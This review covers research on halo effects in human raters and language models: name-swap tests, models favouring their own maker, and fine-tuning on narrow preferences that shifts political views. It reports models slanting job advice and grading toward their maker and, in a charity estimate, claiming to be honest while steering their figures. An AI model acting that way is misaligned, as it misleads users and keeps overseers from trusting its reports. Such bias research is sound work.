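Warning people about the halo effect seems to do little. Wetzel, Wilson and Kort tried it in 1981 and put the result in their paper's title: "forewarned is not forearmed". Raters who are warned still don't know how much to take off a score, and most of Nisbett and Wilson's students had not noticed any influence to correct.

Training changes the ratings more, but doesn't always improve them. Borman (1979), in *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors*, found that training significantly reduced the halo effect in ratings of videotaped performances, more for one job than for another, without making the ratings more accurate. *The Development of Training Programs to Increase Accuracy with Different Rating Formats* cites several studies in which training people to avoid common errors had virtually no effect on accuracy. The worked example suggests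 why. A manager who learns to give each employee a mix of high and low scores might lower the correlation from 0.44 to 0.1, which is further from the true value of 0.3. Training raters to recognise good performance on each quality has improved accuracy more.

Choosing better raters may not help much either. According to *Is halo error a property of the rater*, people who show a strong halo effect in one set of ratings often don't in another. When raters judged different people or saw different behaviour, the size of their error on one occasion correlated only about 0.2 with its size on the next.

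Changing the order in which raters mark answers looks more promising. McMaster University's medical school asked applicants five written questions about themselves. In *Medical School Admissions*, Dore, Hanson and colleagues (2006) had some raters mark all of one applicant's answers before moving on to the next applicant, and others mark every applicant's answer to one question before moving on to the next question. Going question by question made each applicant's scores less alike and increased agreement between raters. The scores also matched applicants' interview results better, which suggests that the extra variation was not just random.

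A stricter method is to have a different rater score each quality. *Halo Effects and Analytic Scoring* (Lai, Wolfe and Vickers, 2012) measured the difference this makes, using 2,000 essays by American seventh-graders. Four groups of 40 trained raters each scored one quality: the development of ideas, organisation, voice, or conventions such as spelling. A fifth group of 40 scored all four. Two raters from each group scored each essay.

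The correlations between the qualities ranged from 0.42 to 0.63 when separate raters scored them, and from 0.55 to 0.75 when the same raters scored all four. Each of the six correlations was higher with the same raters, by 0.12 to 0.17. In terms of the worked example, raising the average from 0.54 to 0.67 would require a common impression that made up a little over a quarter of the variation in scores. This estimate is rough because Lai and colleagues did not assign raters to the groups at random. The groups differed in age, though raters in both agreed with expert scores at similar rates during training.

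Lai and colleagues found signs that even raters who scored only one quality of an essay were influenced by something other than that quality, a result they called "somewhat odd". This may be because the raters all read the same essay, and an essay that impresses one reader tends to impress others. Assigning each quality to a different rater stops one rater's personal impression from affecting every score, but an impression they all share can still do so. For example, if four judges admire the same celebrity and each rates a different trait, their admiration will still affect every score.

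Hiding the person's identity deals with that problem, provided the judges can't guess who it is. Forgas (2011), in *She just doesn't look like a philosopher*, describes teachers who gave the same compositions different marks depending on the name attached, and students who thought a guest lecturer was taller when they heard he was a high-ranking academic. Hiding the name or rank eliminates its influence completely, however large it was.

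Anonymous marking does nothing about impressions that come from the work itself. A marker who enjoys the opening of an essay may overrate its grammar without knowing who wrote it. In Dennis's study of project grades, supervisors who had regular contact with the student showed no more halo effect than markers who did not, so most of the effect presumably came from the project. In *Pursuing fair writing assessment*, Trüb, Lohmann and colleagues (2026) look for features that trigger halo effects in texts that sixth-graders wrote in English as a foreign language.

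## Do models in use let attitudes to a person or company colour other judgments?

Each of Nisbett and Wilson's students saw only one version of the Belgian instructor, so the psychologists had to compare two groups. The same language model can judge both versions, because it keeps no memory between sessions.

Since nothing but the name changes in a name-swap test, any difference in the answers must come from the name or from chance. Researchers repeat each version many times to average out the chance variation:

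effect of the name = average answer with the name − average answer with a comparison name.

The choice of comparison name matters because "Sheryl Crow" points to a famous singer but also suggests a woman from an English-speaking country, and either could affect a rating. Wang and Song (2026), in *When the Text Is Silent*, matched 995 public figures with up to four other names each: one with the same first name, one with the same surname, one a single edit away from the full name, and an unrelated one that fitted the same region and gender. If the answers change only for the exact name, the model must be drawing on what it learned about that person.

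### Famous names

Wang and Song gave three models short notes about job applicants and asked them to rate each applicant's suitability for leadership from 1 to 10, using only the note. Some notes gave the applicant's occupation, age and income, while others mentioned only hobbies. When the note mentioned only hobbies, a famous person's full name raised Gemini 3.8 Flash's average rating from 1.08 to 1.36, and GPT-5.6 Luna's from 4.70 to 4.92. The first name or surname alone had no reliable effect. Claude Sonnet 5.5's ratings showed no effect, but it gave almost every applicant a 5, so an effect could hardly have shown up.

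To check their findings, Wang and Song looked for patterns in 300 of the public figures and then tested those patterns on the other 695. The result for Gemini replicated. For GPT-5.6 Luna, the increase shrank from 0.36 to 0.15 and was no longer statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests.

These averages measure the effect of fame, because they cover actors, athletes, musicians and politicians regardless of the models' opinion of each. A model could have raised its ratings for figures it favoured and lowered them for figures it didn't, and neither change would show in the average.

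Other notes said that an ordinary applicant had once met the famous person briefly at an airport. This sentence raised GPT-5.6 Luna's leadership rating by 0.19 when the rest of the note covered only hobbies, but lowered it by 0.25 when the note was detailed. It also raised the model's estimate of the applicant's income. It had little effect on the other two models. A chance meeting is no evidence of leadership, so the rating should not have changed. But if a good opinion of the famous person was passing to the applicant, it is hard to explain why the rating rose in one case and fell in the other.

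Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, tested whether the backing of the technology investor Peter Thiel or of Elon Musk changed a model's judgment of a business. They asked the model, in the role of an investor, which of two businesses was more likely to succeed. They then added a line saying that Thiel, Musk or Saeid Kazemi backed one of them. Kazemi, who co-wrote the paper, served as the unknown name. Compared with his backing, Thiel's shifted the probability that the model would choose one business over the other by 12.7 percentage points, and Musk's shifted it by 13.2.

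The shift is small compared with others in the same paper. Rewording the question without changing its meaning moved the choice by up to 28 points, and asking from the viewpoint of an environmental activist instead of the founder moved it by 85. When Camuffo and colleagues gave the same pair of businesses to six models, Gemini 2.0 Flash chose business A every time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose business B 85 per cent of the time. The experiment shows that a famous backer can affect the choice, but it used only one pair of texts and 20 runs for each endorsement, which is too little to estimate the usual size of the effect.

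This shift was also not clearly a mistake, because Thiel is a start-up investor whose money and contacts might help a business succeed. The shift would be much harder to defend if his backing had changed which business description the model considered better written.

### Politicians

*Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (Yeste, Greco and colleagues, 2026) compares equally famous politicians. It uses 1,075 posts by the leaders of Spain's three main parties: Pedro Sánchez of the governing centre-left, Alberto Núñez Feijóo of the centre-right and Santiago Abascal of the radical right. The researchers removed the leaders' and parties' names from the posts, then showed models each post with no author and under each leader's name, regardless of who had written it.

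One model, gpt-oss-20b, played all 791 readers, who were invented characters with their own biographies and values. Each character could support a post (+1), stay neutral (0) or reject it (−1). The average was 0.24 when no author was named. Attributing the same posts to Sánchez or Feijóo lowered the average by 0.10, and attributing them to Abascal lowered it by 0.19. The share of responses supporting a post fell from about half to 40 per cent under Abascal's name.

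The penalties for Sánchez and Feijóo were equal overall, but left-wing and right-wing characters differed in which of the two they penalised more. Left-wing characters penalised Sánchez by 0.05, Feijóo by 0.12 and Abascal by 0.29. Right-wing characters penalised Sánchez most, by 0.13, and Feijóo least, by 0.05. Yeste and colleagues did not include a character's left-right position in the prompt. They had the model place each character on that scale in a separate session and used its answers only to sort the results.

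The penalty was largest, at 0.15 to 0.23, when the attribution was implausible, as when a post attacking the government carried its leader's name. Posts that carried their true author's name still lost 0.07 to 0.09.

The experiment is weak evidence of the model's own attitude to these politicians, because the model was playing characters. A model that disliked Abascal would support his posts less, but so would a neutral model that correctly predicted a left-wing reader's reaction to him. Spanish polls support the second explanation. In all 23 monthly polls up to June 2024, the model's knowledge cutoff, respondents on the left, in the centre and on the right ranked the three leaders in the same order as the matching characters did. Since January 2025, right-wing respondents have come to like Abascal more, and their ranking has matched the right-wing characters' in only 4 of 20 polls. The model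 seems to have learned how Spaniards felt about their politicians and to have applied this after it was out of date.

### Clothes, employers and job titles

Two smaller studies of 2026 tested for a halo effect directly, although neither involved a named person. For *Does the Outfit Change the Price?*, Lee (2026) bought a gold-tone necklace for $2.43 and photographed it in four settings: with formal clothes, at a party, with casual clothes in a recycling yard, and lying flat, unworn. Four models priced it from the photographs, with about ten sessions per photograph.

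All four models priced the necklace higher when its wearer was in formal clothes than when it lay flat, by a factor of 1.9 to 3.3. Claude Fable 5 priced it at about $62 instead of $19. The models otherwise followed no common pattern. GPT-5.6 gave its highest price, $128.50, for the party photograph. Kimi K3 priced the necklace lower in the recycling yard than lying flat. Grok 4.5 raised the price whenever someone wore it, and the clothes made little difference.

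Using clothes to price jewellery in a photograph may be sensible, because a picture doesn't show what the metal is and people in tailored blazers probably do wear more expensive necklaces. When Lee showed GPT-5.6 the formal and recycling-yard photographs in one conversation, the formal price was 1.10 times the other, compared with 1.33 times in separate sessions. In most conversations with two photographs, GPT-5.6 said that both showed the same necklace. The smaller gap is consistent with the model using the clothes as evidence about an unknown object, although its first price may also have influenced its second.

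Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, gave five models invented court cases. In a discrimination suit, workers received 1.6 to 3.1 times as much compensation when their employer was a prestigious firm. Liu compares this with a ratio of about 3 in human decisions. The highest ratio, 3.1, came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, but in one of its ten runs with the prestigious firm it awarded $325 million. Without that award, the ratio would fall to about 1.9.

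The other cases gave weaker results. DeepSeek V3.1 gave a doctor who stole from patients a sentence one year longer than it gave a receptionist who did the same. For the three other models that answered, the gap was less than four months, and it was not always the doctor who got the longer sentence. When an expert witness came from Yale instead of Ohio State, the models rated a death sentence 0.1 to 0.6 points out of 10 less likely, compared with 1.5 points in a human study. Claude Sonnet 4 gave no usable answer in either case.

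Liu treats all three results as halo effects, but a good impression of the firm or the doctor should have led to lighter penalties. The models' outputs may instead reflect assumptions that a prestigious firm pays higher wages and can afford higher damages, or that a doctor who steals from patients betrays more trust.

### A model's own maker

The evidence of favouritism is stronger for companies, partly because researchers can compare models from different makers. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* used a word-association task in which researchers gave a model a list of strongly positive and negative words, such as "wonderful" and "terrible", and asked it to write one of two names after each. A score of 100 per cent means the model always paired its own side with the positive words and the rival with the negative ones, and 50 per cent means no preference.

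On its public website, GPT-4o favoured its own name over a rival's, with a score of 90 per cent or more. Through the programming interface, where it had no system prompt and no reliable information about which model it was, it scored close to 50. The preference returned when the researchers added a line saying that it was ChatGPT. The researchers then told models that they were a competing model, and repeated the test with the names of companies and their chief executives.

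| Model tested and pairing | Score when told its true identity | Score when told it was the rival |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: OpenAI over Google | 98% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Google over OpenAI | 85% | 44% |
| GPT-4o: Sam Altman (OpenAI) over Sundar Pichai (Google) | 38% | 9% |
| GPT-4o: Altman over Dario Amodei (Anthropic) | 80% | 67% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Pichai over Altman | 96% | 95% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash: Pichai over Amodei | 97% | 96% |

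Changing the identity affected the chief executives' scores less than the companies' scores, and the effect on Gemini's comparison of Pichai with Amodei could have been due to chance. GPT-4o preferred Google's chief executive to OpenAI's even when it had the correct identity. The preference for a company therefore extends to the person who runs it, but other associations with that person can outweigh that preference.

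Word associations may not affect decisions, so the researchers also asked for ratings out of 7. One applicant for a marketing manager job had complimented ChatGPT and dismissed Gemini, and another had done the reverse. When GPT-4o was assigned the identity of ChatGPT, it gave ChatGPT's admirer 5.17 and Gemini's admirer 4.98. When it was assigned the identity of Gemini, it gave ChatGPT's admirer 5.05 and Gemini's admirer 5.12. Ratings of security software and medical chatbots that ran on one model or the other shifted in similar ways. In 20 of 24 comparisons, the tested model gave the higher rating to the candidate or product that matched its assigned identity. The differences were mostly under a quarter of a point, and both models are now old.

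Finke and Casper tested newer models on bad news about AI companies. xAI's models showed a partiality of 0.148, or roughly 0.6 of a point on the graders' five-point scale. DeepSeek's models came next at 0.082, followed by Anthropic's at 0.047 and OpenAI's at 0.036. They found no effect for Alibaba's, Meta's and Google's models, which scored between −0.011 and 0.004. They had few stories about DeepSeek and Alibaba, so those two results may not apply to other news.

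One story concerned Grok's habit of looking up Musk's posts before answering. When the prompt asked how a user should respond, Grok 4.3 replied "No changes needed" and praised xAI's transparency and speed. Finke and Casper chose this reply as an extreme example. At all four companies with a measurable effect, the newest model was the company's least partial. That could be real progress, or newer models may be better at recognising a test.

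### Forecasts, job advice and grading

*Value Leakage* looks for the same favouritism in ordinary requests for help. The title refers to a model's own values influencing its answer against what the user wants. In the AI Bubble task, the investment question from the first section, the gap in Anthropic's favour was 2.3 to 6.5 percentage points across the three Claude models. The gap varied with the wording, and Claude Opus 4.6 showed no reliable difference in one of the three versions of the question.

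In the AGI Tweet task, the company is less relevant to the question. The user quotes a post by Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, arguing that language models will not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people across most kinds of work. The post ends with a company tag, such as "cc Anthropic". The user then asks for the probability that language models will lead to AGI by 2035, at any company. With Anthropic tagged, Claude Opus 4.7 gave a probability 3.2 points higher on average. The gap was similar for Opus 4.8 and much smaller for Opus 4.6. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a probability 3.9 points lower when the post tagged Google, mostly because of one of the three wordings.

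Favouritism is harder for a user to notice in the Job Offer task. The user has an interesting job at one company and a better-paid but duller offer from another. They ask for research papers, with short summaries, on how much interesting work matters. A second model scored each summary from 0 (a clear argument for staying) to 100 (a clear argument for leaving). All the Claude models presented the research as more favourable to leaving when Anthropic had made the offer than when the user already worked there.

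Claude Fable 5 did this partly through its choice of papers. "Crafting a Job" argues that employees can reshape their work to make it more meaningful, which makes a dull offer sound better. Fable 5 cited it in 50 per cent of answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in 15 per cent when the user would be leaving Anthropic. Its summaries of the paper also leaned further towards leaving, with an average score of 60 instead of 53. The user would get slanted advice even if every paper on the list were real and relevant.

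For the Agentic Grading task, the researchers had one model write four answers to each question, then randomly labelled the answers as the work of two Anthropic and two OpenAI models. Claude Code and Codex, the two companies' coding agents, then chose the best answer. Without bias, they would have picked each label 25 per cent of the time. On mathematical proofs, Claude Code picked the label "claude-opus-3" 37 per cent of the time and "gpt-4o" 26 per cent. Codex preferred "gpt-4o" on everyday questions but picked the two labels equally often on proofs.

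| Task | Anthropic's models | OpenAI's models | Google's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Bubble | Favour Anthropic by 2.3 to 6.5 points | No bias | 1.2 points against Google |
| AGI Tweet | Favour Anthropic by up to 3.2 points | No bias | 3.9 points against Google |
| Job Offer | Favour Anthropic | No bias | Slightly against Google |
| Agentic Grading | Favour Anthropic's labels | Favour OpenAI's labels in some comparisons | Not tested |
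| Negative news stories | Partiality of 0.047 | Partiality of 0.036 | No effect found |

Only Anthropic's models favour their maker in every row. This comparison is somewhat unfair to them, because *Value Leakage* developed most of its tasks by trying them on Claude. But Finke and Casper did not select their news stories that way, and they also found an effect for Anthropic. OpenAI's models show that favouritism in one task need not appear in another.

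### Whether the models disclose it

A user could allow for a bias that the model admitted. To find out how often this happens, the researchers first had to estimate how many answers were biased, because a single forecast of 30 per cent could be biased or honest. In the AI Bubble task, they took the middle answer for other companies as the dividing line and counted every answer below it as favourable. The share of biased answers is then

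(*F* − *B*) ÷ (1 − *B*),

where *F* is the share of favourable answers when the prompt names the model's own company, and *B* is the share when it names another. By construction, *B* is about 0.5. If 70 per cent of the answers about Anthropic are favourable, *F* is 0.7 and the share of biased answers is 0.2 ÷ 0.5, or 40 per cent.

The researchers then sorted each model's written reasoning by how openly it acknowledged a bias. They gave each model the benefit of the doubt by assuming that its most candid favourable answers were the biased ones. For closed models, they mostly saw summaries of the reasoning.

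In the AI Bubble task, Claude models often noted that they had a conflict of interest but seldom said that it had affected the estimate. In the AGI Tweet task, they mostly didn't mention bias. In the Job Offer task, most models raised the possibility of bias in less than 1 per cent of their answers. Claude Fable 5 was the exception. It mentioned a conflict of interest in about 58 per cent of its reasoning traces when Anthropic had made the offer, but in only 5 per cent when Anthropic was the current employer. The grading agents never told the user that the labels had influenced them.

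Some models went further and denied being biased, most clearly in a task that involved no company. The user asked for the number of spots on all living giraffes and said that money would go to a good cause if the estimate was above a certain threshold or, in other sessions, below it. Claude models repeatedly wrote that they were giving an honest estimate while revising their figures until they fell on the side that helped the good cause. Qwen and Gemini models often said that they were aiming for that side.

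*Value Leakage* offers two explanations for the denials. The models may intend to be unbiased but be unable to detect that they are failing, or training may have penalised admissions of bias. Nisbett and Wilson's students also denied an influence that the experiment had revealed. Lee's results show that a model can acknowledge an influence when asked. After learning the true price, Claude Fable 5 agreed in all 24 sessions that a different outfit would have changed its estimate. This is weak evidence that the model had known about the influence all along, because a direct question asked after the truth has come out invites that answer.

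### What instructions to be fair changed

The effect of asking for fairness varied with the model and the wording. In the grading task, telling the agents to load only the columns "appropriate for a fair, objective assessment of answer quality" removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. When told to load only the questions and answers, both became unbiased because they no longer saw the labels.

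Instructions have reduced bias less when the model can still see the name or the clothes. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, answers favoured the side of the model's assigned identity 65.6 per cent of the time, and 64.9 per cent of the time after an instruction to be neutral and unbiased. Lee's instruction to ignore clothing and setting reduced the ratio between Claude Fable 5's formal and recycling-yard prices from 3.3 to 2.6, but had no reliable effect on the other three models.

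Pressure to be accurate can make models less accurate. In another part of their study, Wang and Song asked models to record a person's occupation only if a short text stated or implied it. When the text gave no clue, GPT-5.6 Luna filled in the real occupation of the celebrity with that name 17 per cent of the time. This rose to about 26 per cent after a warning that experts would check the labels and remove inaccurate annotators. A more specific reminder, that the person might share a celebrity's name but was someone else, eliminated these answers.

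### When a name is useful information

Almost all the occupations that GPT-5.6 Luna filled in were true of the celebrity. If a friend mentioned that Sheryl Crow kept a vegetable garden, most people would assume the friend meant the singer. Wang and Song call such labels "factually correct but methodologically invalid", because the task was to record what was in the text. The three models used the name only to fill gaps, and none of them replaced a different job given in the text, such as plumber, with the famous person's real one.

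The same objection applies to many name-swap tests. If a model rates a product more highly when it comes from a particular company, the rating may only reflect accurate information that the company makes good products. Researchers can check for this in several ways.

Researchers can vary the identity of the judge as well as the name being judged. If OpenAI's technology really were better than Google's, a fair judge would prefer it whatever its own identity. But GPT-4o's ratings of identical products and job candidates changed with the identity that researchers assigned to it, although its weights and its knowledge of both companies stayed the same. This is the best evidence against the objection that such preferences reflect real differences in quality. Finke and Casper make a similar comparison between models, checking whether a company's models judge bad news about the company less harshly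 than other companies' models do. This evidence is slightly weaker because a company's models might have more background information about its stories, though adjusting for each model's knowledge cutoff made almost no difference.

Researchers can also choose a question to which the name is irrelevant. The AI Bubble task does this only partly, because some models thought the question was about the company the user might invest in. Gemini's less favourable forecasts for Google mostly came with reasoning about Google's own prospects. Models have less reason to interpret the AGI Tweet question as being about one company, since the tag is incidental and the question covers every company.

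A third check is to compare a model's choices with its ratings of the models named on the labels. In the grading task, Claude Opus 4.7 rated GPT-4o above Claude 3 Opus at answering everyday questions, yet Claude Code, which runs on Opus 4.7, more often chose answers with the Claude label. GPT-5.4 showed the opposite mismatch. For proofs, however, Claude's choices matched its ratings. A third grader, from Alibaba's Qwen family, also favoured Anthropic's labels, although it had no obvious stake in the result. Some of Claude Code's apparent preference for Claude may therefore come from a reputation that also influences other models.

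The studies of named people lack an equally strong check. Camuffo and colleagues cannot separate Thiel's fame from the commercial value of his support, and Wang and Song's models might reasonably have taken an applicant called Sheryl Crow for the singer. The evidence for favouritism towards companies is stronger, though most of the effects are small.

### How far these effects reach

The higher leadership ratings for famous names are the closest these studies come to showing that a preference spreads from one of a person's traits to another. But nobody measured whether the model preferred the people whose ratings rose, or why. There is much better evidence that preferences spread by association, because a model's preference for its maker affected its judgments of chief executives, job candidates, software, bad news and the work of other models.

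The AGI Tweet task comes closest to showing spread beyond the person or company, because its question is about a whole technology. But the prompt still names Anthropic, and Anthropic's future depends on the answer. None of these studies measured whether a model that favours Anthropic or Musk also judges unrelated topics, such as the fall of Rome, differently when the conversation mentions neither Anthropic nor Musk.

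A name-swap test cannot detect a preference's spread into questions that don't mention the person, because there is no name to swap. If a preference had shifted every answer a model gives about Roman history, the shift would be the same under both names, so the test would show no difference. To detect it, a researcher would have to train the preference into one copy of a model and ask the same questions of that copy and one without the preference.

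## What happens when a narrow preference is trained into a model?

A non-exhaustive search of the research found no experiment in which researchers trained a model to favour one person and then asked it about subjects that don't involve that person. The nearest case is *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, in which models came to name Ronald Reagan or Joseph Stalin as their favourite leader, though they sometimes named Lenin instead of Stalin. The researchers asked only about favourites.

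Other researchers have trained models to favour sports teams, kinds of music or schools of economics, and then measured the models' opinions on unrelated topics. These opinions usually change. In some experiments they shift in the direction the researchers expected, and in others the change looks close to random.

### Sports teams and politics

In *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*, Terry (2026) made two fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba. Every training example paired a question about the model's favourite sports team with a team's name, such as "Clemson football". Terry trained the southern version on 99 teams in the American South and the coastal version on 98 teams in coastal states, expecting the southern version to become more conservative and the coastal version more liberal.

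Terry registered the nine test questions in advance. They covered gay marriage, abortion, gun rights, immigration, social welfare, climate change, the two main parties and ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. The models answered each question with a single digit from 0 to 9. Terry recorded the probabilities of the five most likely answers, which show how consistently a model would give the same rating.

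On eight of the nine questions, the original model gave one rating a probability above 95 per cent. Both fine-tuned versions spread the probability over more ratings, and on some questions the centre of the distribution moved by several points. Both often rated their support for ICE at 0, where the original gave 5, and occasionally gave gay marriage a 1, where the original almost always gave 9.

But Terry's prediction failed, because the two versions mostly changed in the same way. Both became more supportive of gun rights, a conservative position in the United States, and both also supported abortion, a liberal one.

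Training on opposite preferences makes it possible to separate two sources of change. If *a* is the change in an answer after training on southern teams and *b* is the change after training on coastal teams, then

shared part = (*a* + *b*) ÷ 2

opposed part = (*a* − *b*) ÷ 2.

If the southern version moved by 3 points and the coastal version by 2 in the same direction, the shared part would be 2.5 and the opposed part 0.5. The shared part reflects what the two sets of examples have in common, such as naming a favourite without hesitation, while the opposed part reflects which teams the model learned to favour. In Terry's results, most of the change was shared.

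Terry suggests that the models may have learned to express opinions. The original model tends to deny having any, and the training consisted entirely of definite answers to questions about taste. The models may also have become less coherent. To check, Terry took some of the most surprising ratings and asked the models 50 times to explain each one. The southern version sometimes defended its rating of 1 for gay marriage, sometimes said it should have answered 9, and once replied that marriage equality was "a basic human right". The coastal version explained its rating of 9 for abortion with "Shafts of anxiety drive taco ingredient selection".

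Incoherence would explain why the ratings spread out, but it explains the frequent zeros for ICE less well, since random errors around a rating of 5 should go up as well as down. A model that had learned to give strong opinions might produce those zeros. Training a version on definite answers about something with no regional associations, such as favourite colours, would have shown whether sports mattered at all, but Terry did not do this.

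### Economics and musical taste

Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, found a much clearer pattern. They fine-tuned three versions of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 200 economics questions, one with right-leaning answers, one with left-leaning answers and one with balanced answers. Claude Opus 4 wrote all the answers in dry academic prose, with instructions not to mention parties or politicians. On the best way to raise taxes, for example, the right-leaning answer stresses economic efficiency and the left-leaning one stresses inequality.

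They also trained versions on 100 casual questions about music. One version learned to answer "Country every time" when asked to choose between country and hip-hop, and the other learned to answer "Hip-hop, hands down". Six models from different companies, which were not shown the intended labels, mostly agreed on which answers to these questions and the test questions were left- or right-coded.

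To measure how far the training spread, Graham and colleagues asked the original and fine-tuned models about topics absent from the examples. GPT-4.1 then scored each answer from 0 (strongly right-leaning) to 1 (strongly left-leaning). For a question *p* and a quality *k*, the shift is

Δₖ(*p*) = average score of the fine-tuned model − average score of the original model,

where each average covers several answers to the same question. They average these shifts over all the questions on a topic. The breadth of the spread is the range of topics on which that average differs from zero by more than chance. If a model's answers on health move from 0.55 to 0.35, for instance, its shift on health is −0.20, meaning to the right.

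The right-leaning and left-leaning economics versions both shifted in the expected direction on all ten of the main test topics, which included criminal justice, health, personal relationships and history before 1900. Their average shifts were −0.20 and +0.20, respectively. The versions trained on music moved almost as far. Learning to prefer country music shifted answers on the environment (−0.31) more than answers on cultural taste (−0.20).

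These shifts also appeared on everyday topics. The right-leaning economics version moved by −0.18 on consumer preferences and −0.05 on leisure, while the left-leaning version moved by +0.16 and +0.13.

Graham and colleagues used questions about hobbies, games and practical skills as a negative control, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious. Answers to these questions should not change if the effect is truly political. The right-leaning version moved by only −0.02. The left-leaning version moved by +0.05, which is small but a quarter of its average shift on the main topics. Some of that shift may come from a more general change in how the model writes.

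The scoring may be a weakness, because the judge looked for subtle signs such as whether an answer emphasised individuals or society. A model could score as right-wing on health just by picking up an economist's vocabulary, without favouring any different policy. Graham and colleagues therefore ran a test without a judge, in which models chose between a left-coded and a right-coded answer to each of 159 questions. The original model chose the left-coded answer 70 per cent of the time, the right-leaning economics version 42 per cent and the left-leaning version 86 per cent. These figures average over both orders of the options, which matters because the original model and especially the right-leaning version tended to pick whichever came first.

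The effect of tone on the spread also depended on how it was measured. When Graham and colleagues rewrote the right-leaning economics answers in a chatbot's friendly tone, the average shift in the judge's scores fell from −0.20 to −0.13. But in the forced choices, the model trained on the friendly answers moved further right than the one trained on the academic answers. The judge's scores may have reflected the academic answers' dry prose as well as their views.

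Questionnaires written by people gave similar results. The Wahl-O-Mat, a German government-funded tool, compares a user's views with the positions of political parties. The original GPT-4.1's answers matched the Greens most closely, at 86 per cent, and matched the far-right AfD at 24 per cent. The answers of the version trained to prefer country music matched the AfD at 89 per cent. None of its training examples mentioned Germany or any political party.

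Some of those examples, however, expressed more than a taste in music. The model learned to recommend songs with "lyrics that aren't filthy" when asked what to play for children. A person could infer something about the speaker's politics from that phrase even if the speaker were recommending jazz.

Incoherence might explain Terry's results, but it can't explain these as easily, because every version trained on economics or music scored within one percentage point of the original GPT-4.1 on a test of school mathematics. But some of the spread may come from the words "left" and "right" themselves. When asked to choose physical directions, such as which way to turn at a fork, models trained on right-leaning economics chose "right", "clockwise" or "starboard" 54 to 55 per cent of the time. The original did so 47 per cent of the time and the left-leaning versions 39 to 42 per cent, while the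 choice between east and west did not change.

### Examples in the prompt and examples in training

A model may shift its opinions as soon as it sees a few examples, without any change to its weights. This is called few-shot prompting. Graham and colleagues put five randomly chosen training examples in the original model's system prompt, as samples of how it should answer, and repeated the test with different draws. They call the difference between the two shifts amplification:

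amplification = shift after fine-tuning − shift after few-shot prompting.

On new economics questions, putting the examples in the prompt had most of the effect of fine-tuning on them. The right-leaning examples shifted the answers by −0.21 in the prompt and −0.26 after fine-tuning. On other topics, the result depended on whether the examples leaned left or right.

| Topic | Right-leaning: fine-tuned | Right-leaning: prompted | Amplification | Left-leaning: fine-tuned | Left-leaning: prompted | Amplification |
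|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal justice | −0.31 | +0.11 | −0.42 | +0.18 | +0.19 | 0.00 |
| Environment | −0.22 | −0.11 | −0.11 | +0.19 | +0.15 | +0.04 |
| Health | −0.18 | +0.02 | −0.19 | +0.24 | +0.19 | +0.04 |
| History before 1900 | −0.22 | +0.01 | −0.23 | +0.22 | +0.12 | +0.10 |
| Cultural taste | −0.11 | −0.04 | −0.07 | +0.21 | +0.15 | +0.06 |

(Some differences are off by 0.01 because of rounding.)

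Averaged over all ten topics, few-shot prompting produced more than three quarters of the leftward shift that fine-tuning did, but almost none of the rightward shift. Graham and colleagues recommend prompting as a way to preview the effects of fine-tuning with little compute. This works for the left-leaning examples but not for the right-leaning ones, which moved answers on criminal justice slightly left when used as prompts and far to the right when used for fine-tuning.

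The researchers found the largest gaps on answers that safety training would normally suppress, and they suggest that examples in a prompt cannot override that training. The original model's leftward lean may also matter, because the right-leaning examples have to overcome it. Either way, a model that seems unaffected by a few flattering examples about a person in its prompt could still change if a developer trained it on them.

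### A second model

Graham and colleagues repeated the experiment on Gemma-3 12B, a smaller open model from Google. The table below shows shared and opposed change for both models, calculated from their results and averaged over political and social topics.

| Model and training | Right-coded version | Left-coded version | Shared part | Opposed part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, economics | −0.20 | +0.20 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
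| GPT-4.1, country or hip-hop and pop | −0.22 | +0.15 | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4.1, classical or popular music | −0.03 | +0.16 | +0.06 | 0.09 |
| Gemma, economics | −0.04 | +0.09 | +0.02 | 0.06 |
| Gemma, country or hip-hop and pop | −0.04 | +0.02 | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| Gemma, classical or popular music | +0.01 | +0.08 | +0.05 | 0.03 |

The opposed part is positive in every row, so the content of the examples affected both models, though the effect was much weaker on Gemma. The country-music version of Gemma moved right on education (−0.15) but left on politics outside the West (+0.10), so these shifts partly cancel in its average.

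Gemma's result for balanced economics is harder to explain. Answers meant to take neither side moved it by −0.06, further right than the right-leaning answers did. The balanced version of GPT-4.1 also moved right, by 0.05. Even measured answers about taxes and trade may push a model to the right, perhaps because economists write about incentives more than most people do. But that would not explain why adding a right-wing slant weakened the effect on Gemma.

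Forced choices gave a more orderly result. Gemma's original version chose the left-coded answer 39 per cent of the time. The balanced economics version chose it 32 per cent of the time, the right-leaning one 21 per cent and the left-leaning one 46 per cent. The music versions ranged from 12 per cent after training on country to 54 per cent after training on hip-hop and pop. The Gemma results therefore support the direction of the effect, but its size depends heavily on how it is measured.

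### Style, unpopular tastes and fruit

The closest experiment to a test of a famous person's influence used text that imitated his style. *Training on Non-Political but Trump-Style Text Causes LLMs* used a model to rewrite 848 excerpts from an essay on evolution by the naturalist Alfred Russel Wallace in the style of Donald Trump's tweets. A model also rated almost all the rewritten excerpts as politically neutral, and more of the rest as left-wing than right-wing. After training on them, GPT-4.1 gave significantly more authoritarian answers on the political compass test, a questionnaire about economic and social views. Mixing the rewritten excerpts half and half with the originals reduced the effect.

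Training had linked a way of writing about beetles and birds to opinions about authority. But the model had learned to imitate Trump's style, which is different from learning to favor him. A comedian can parody Trump's style without supporting him, and a devoted supporter might write in dry legal prose.

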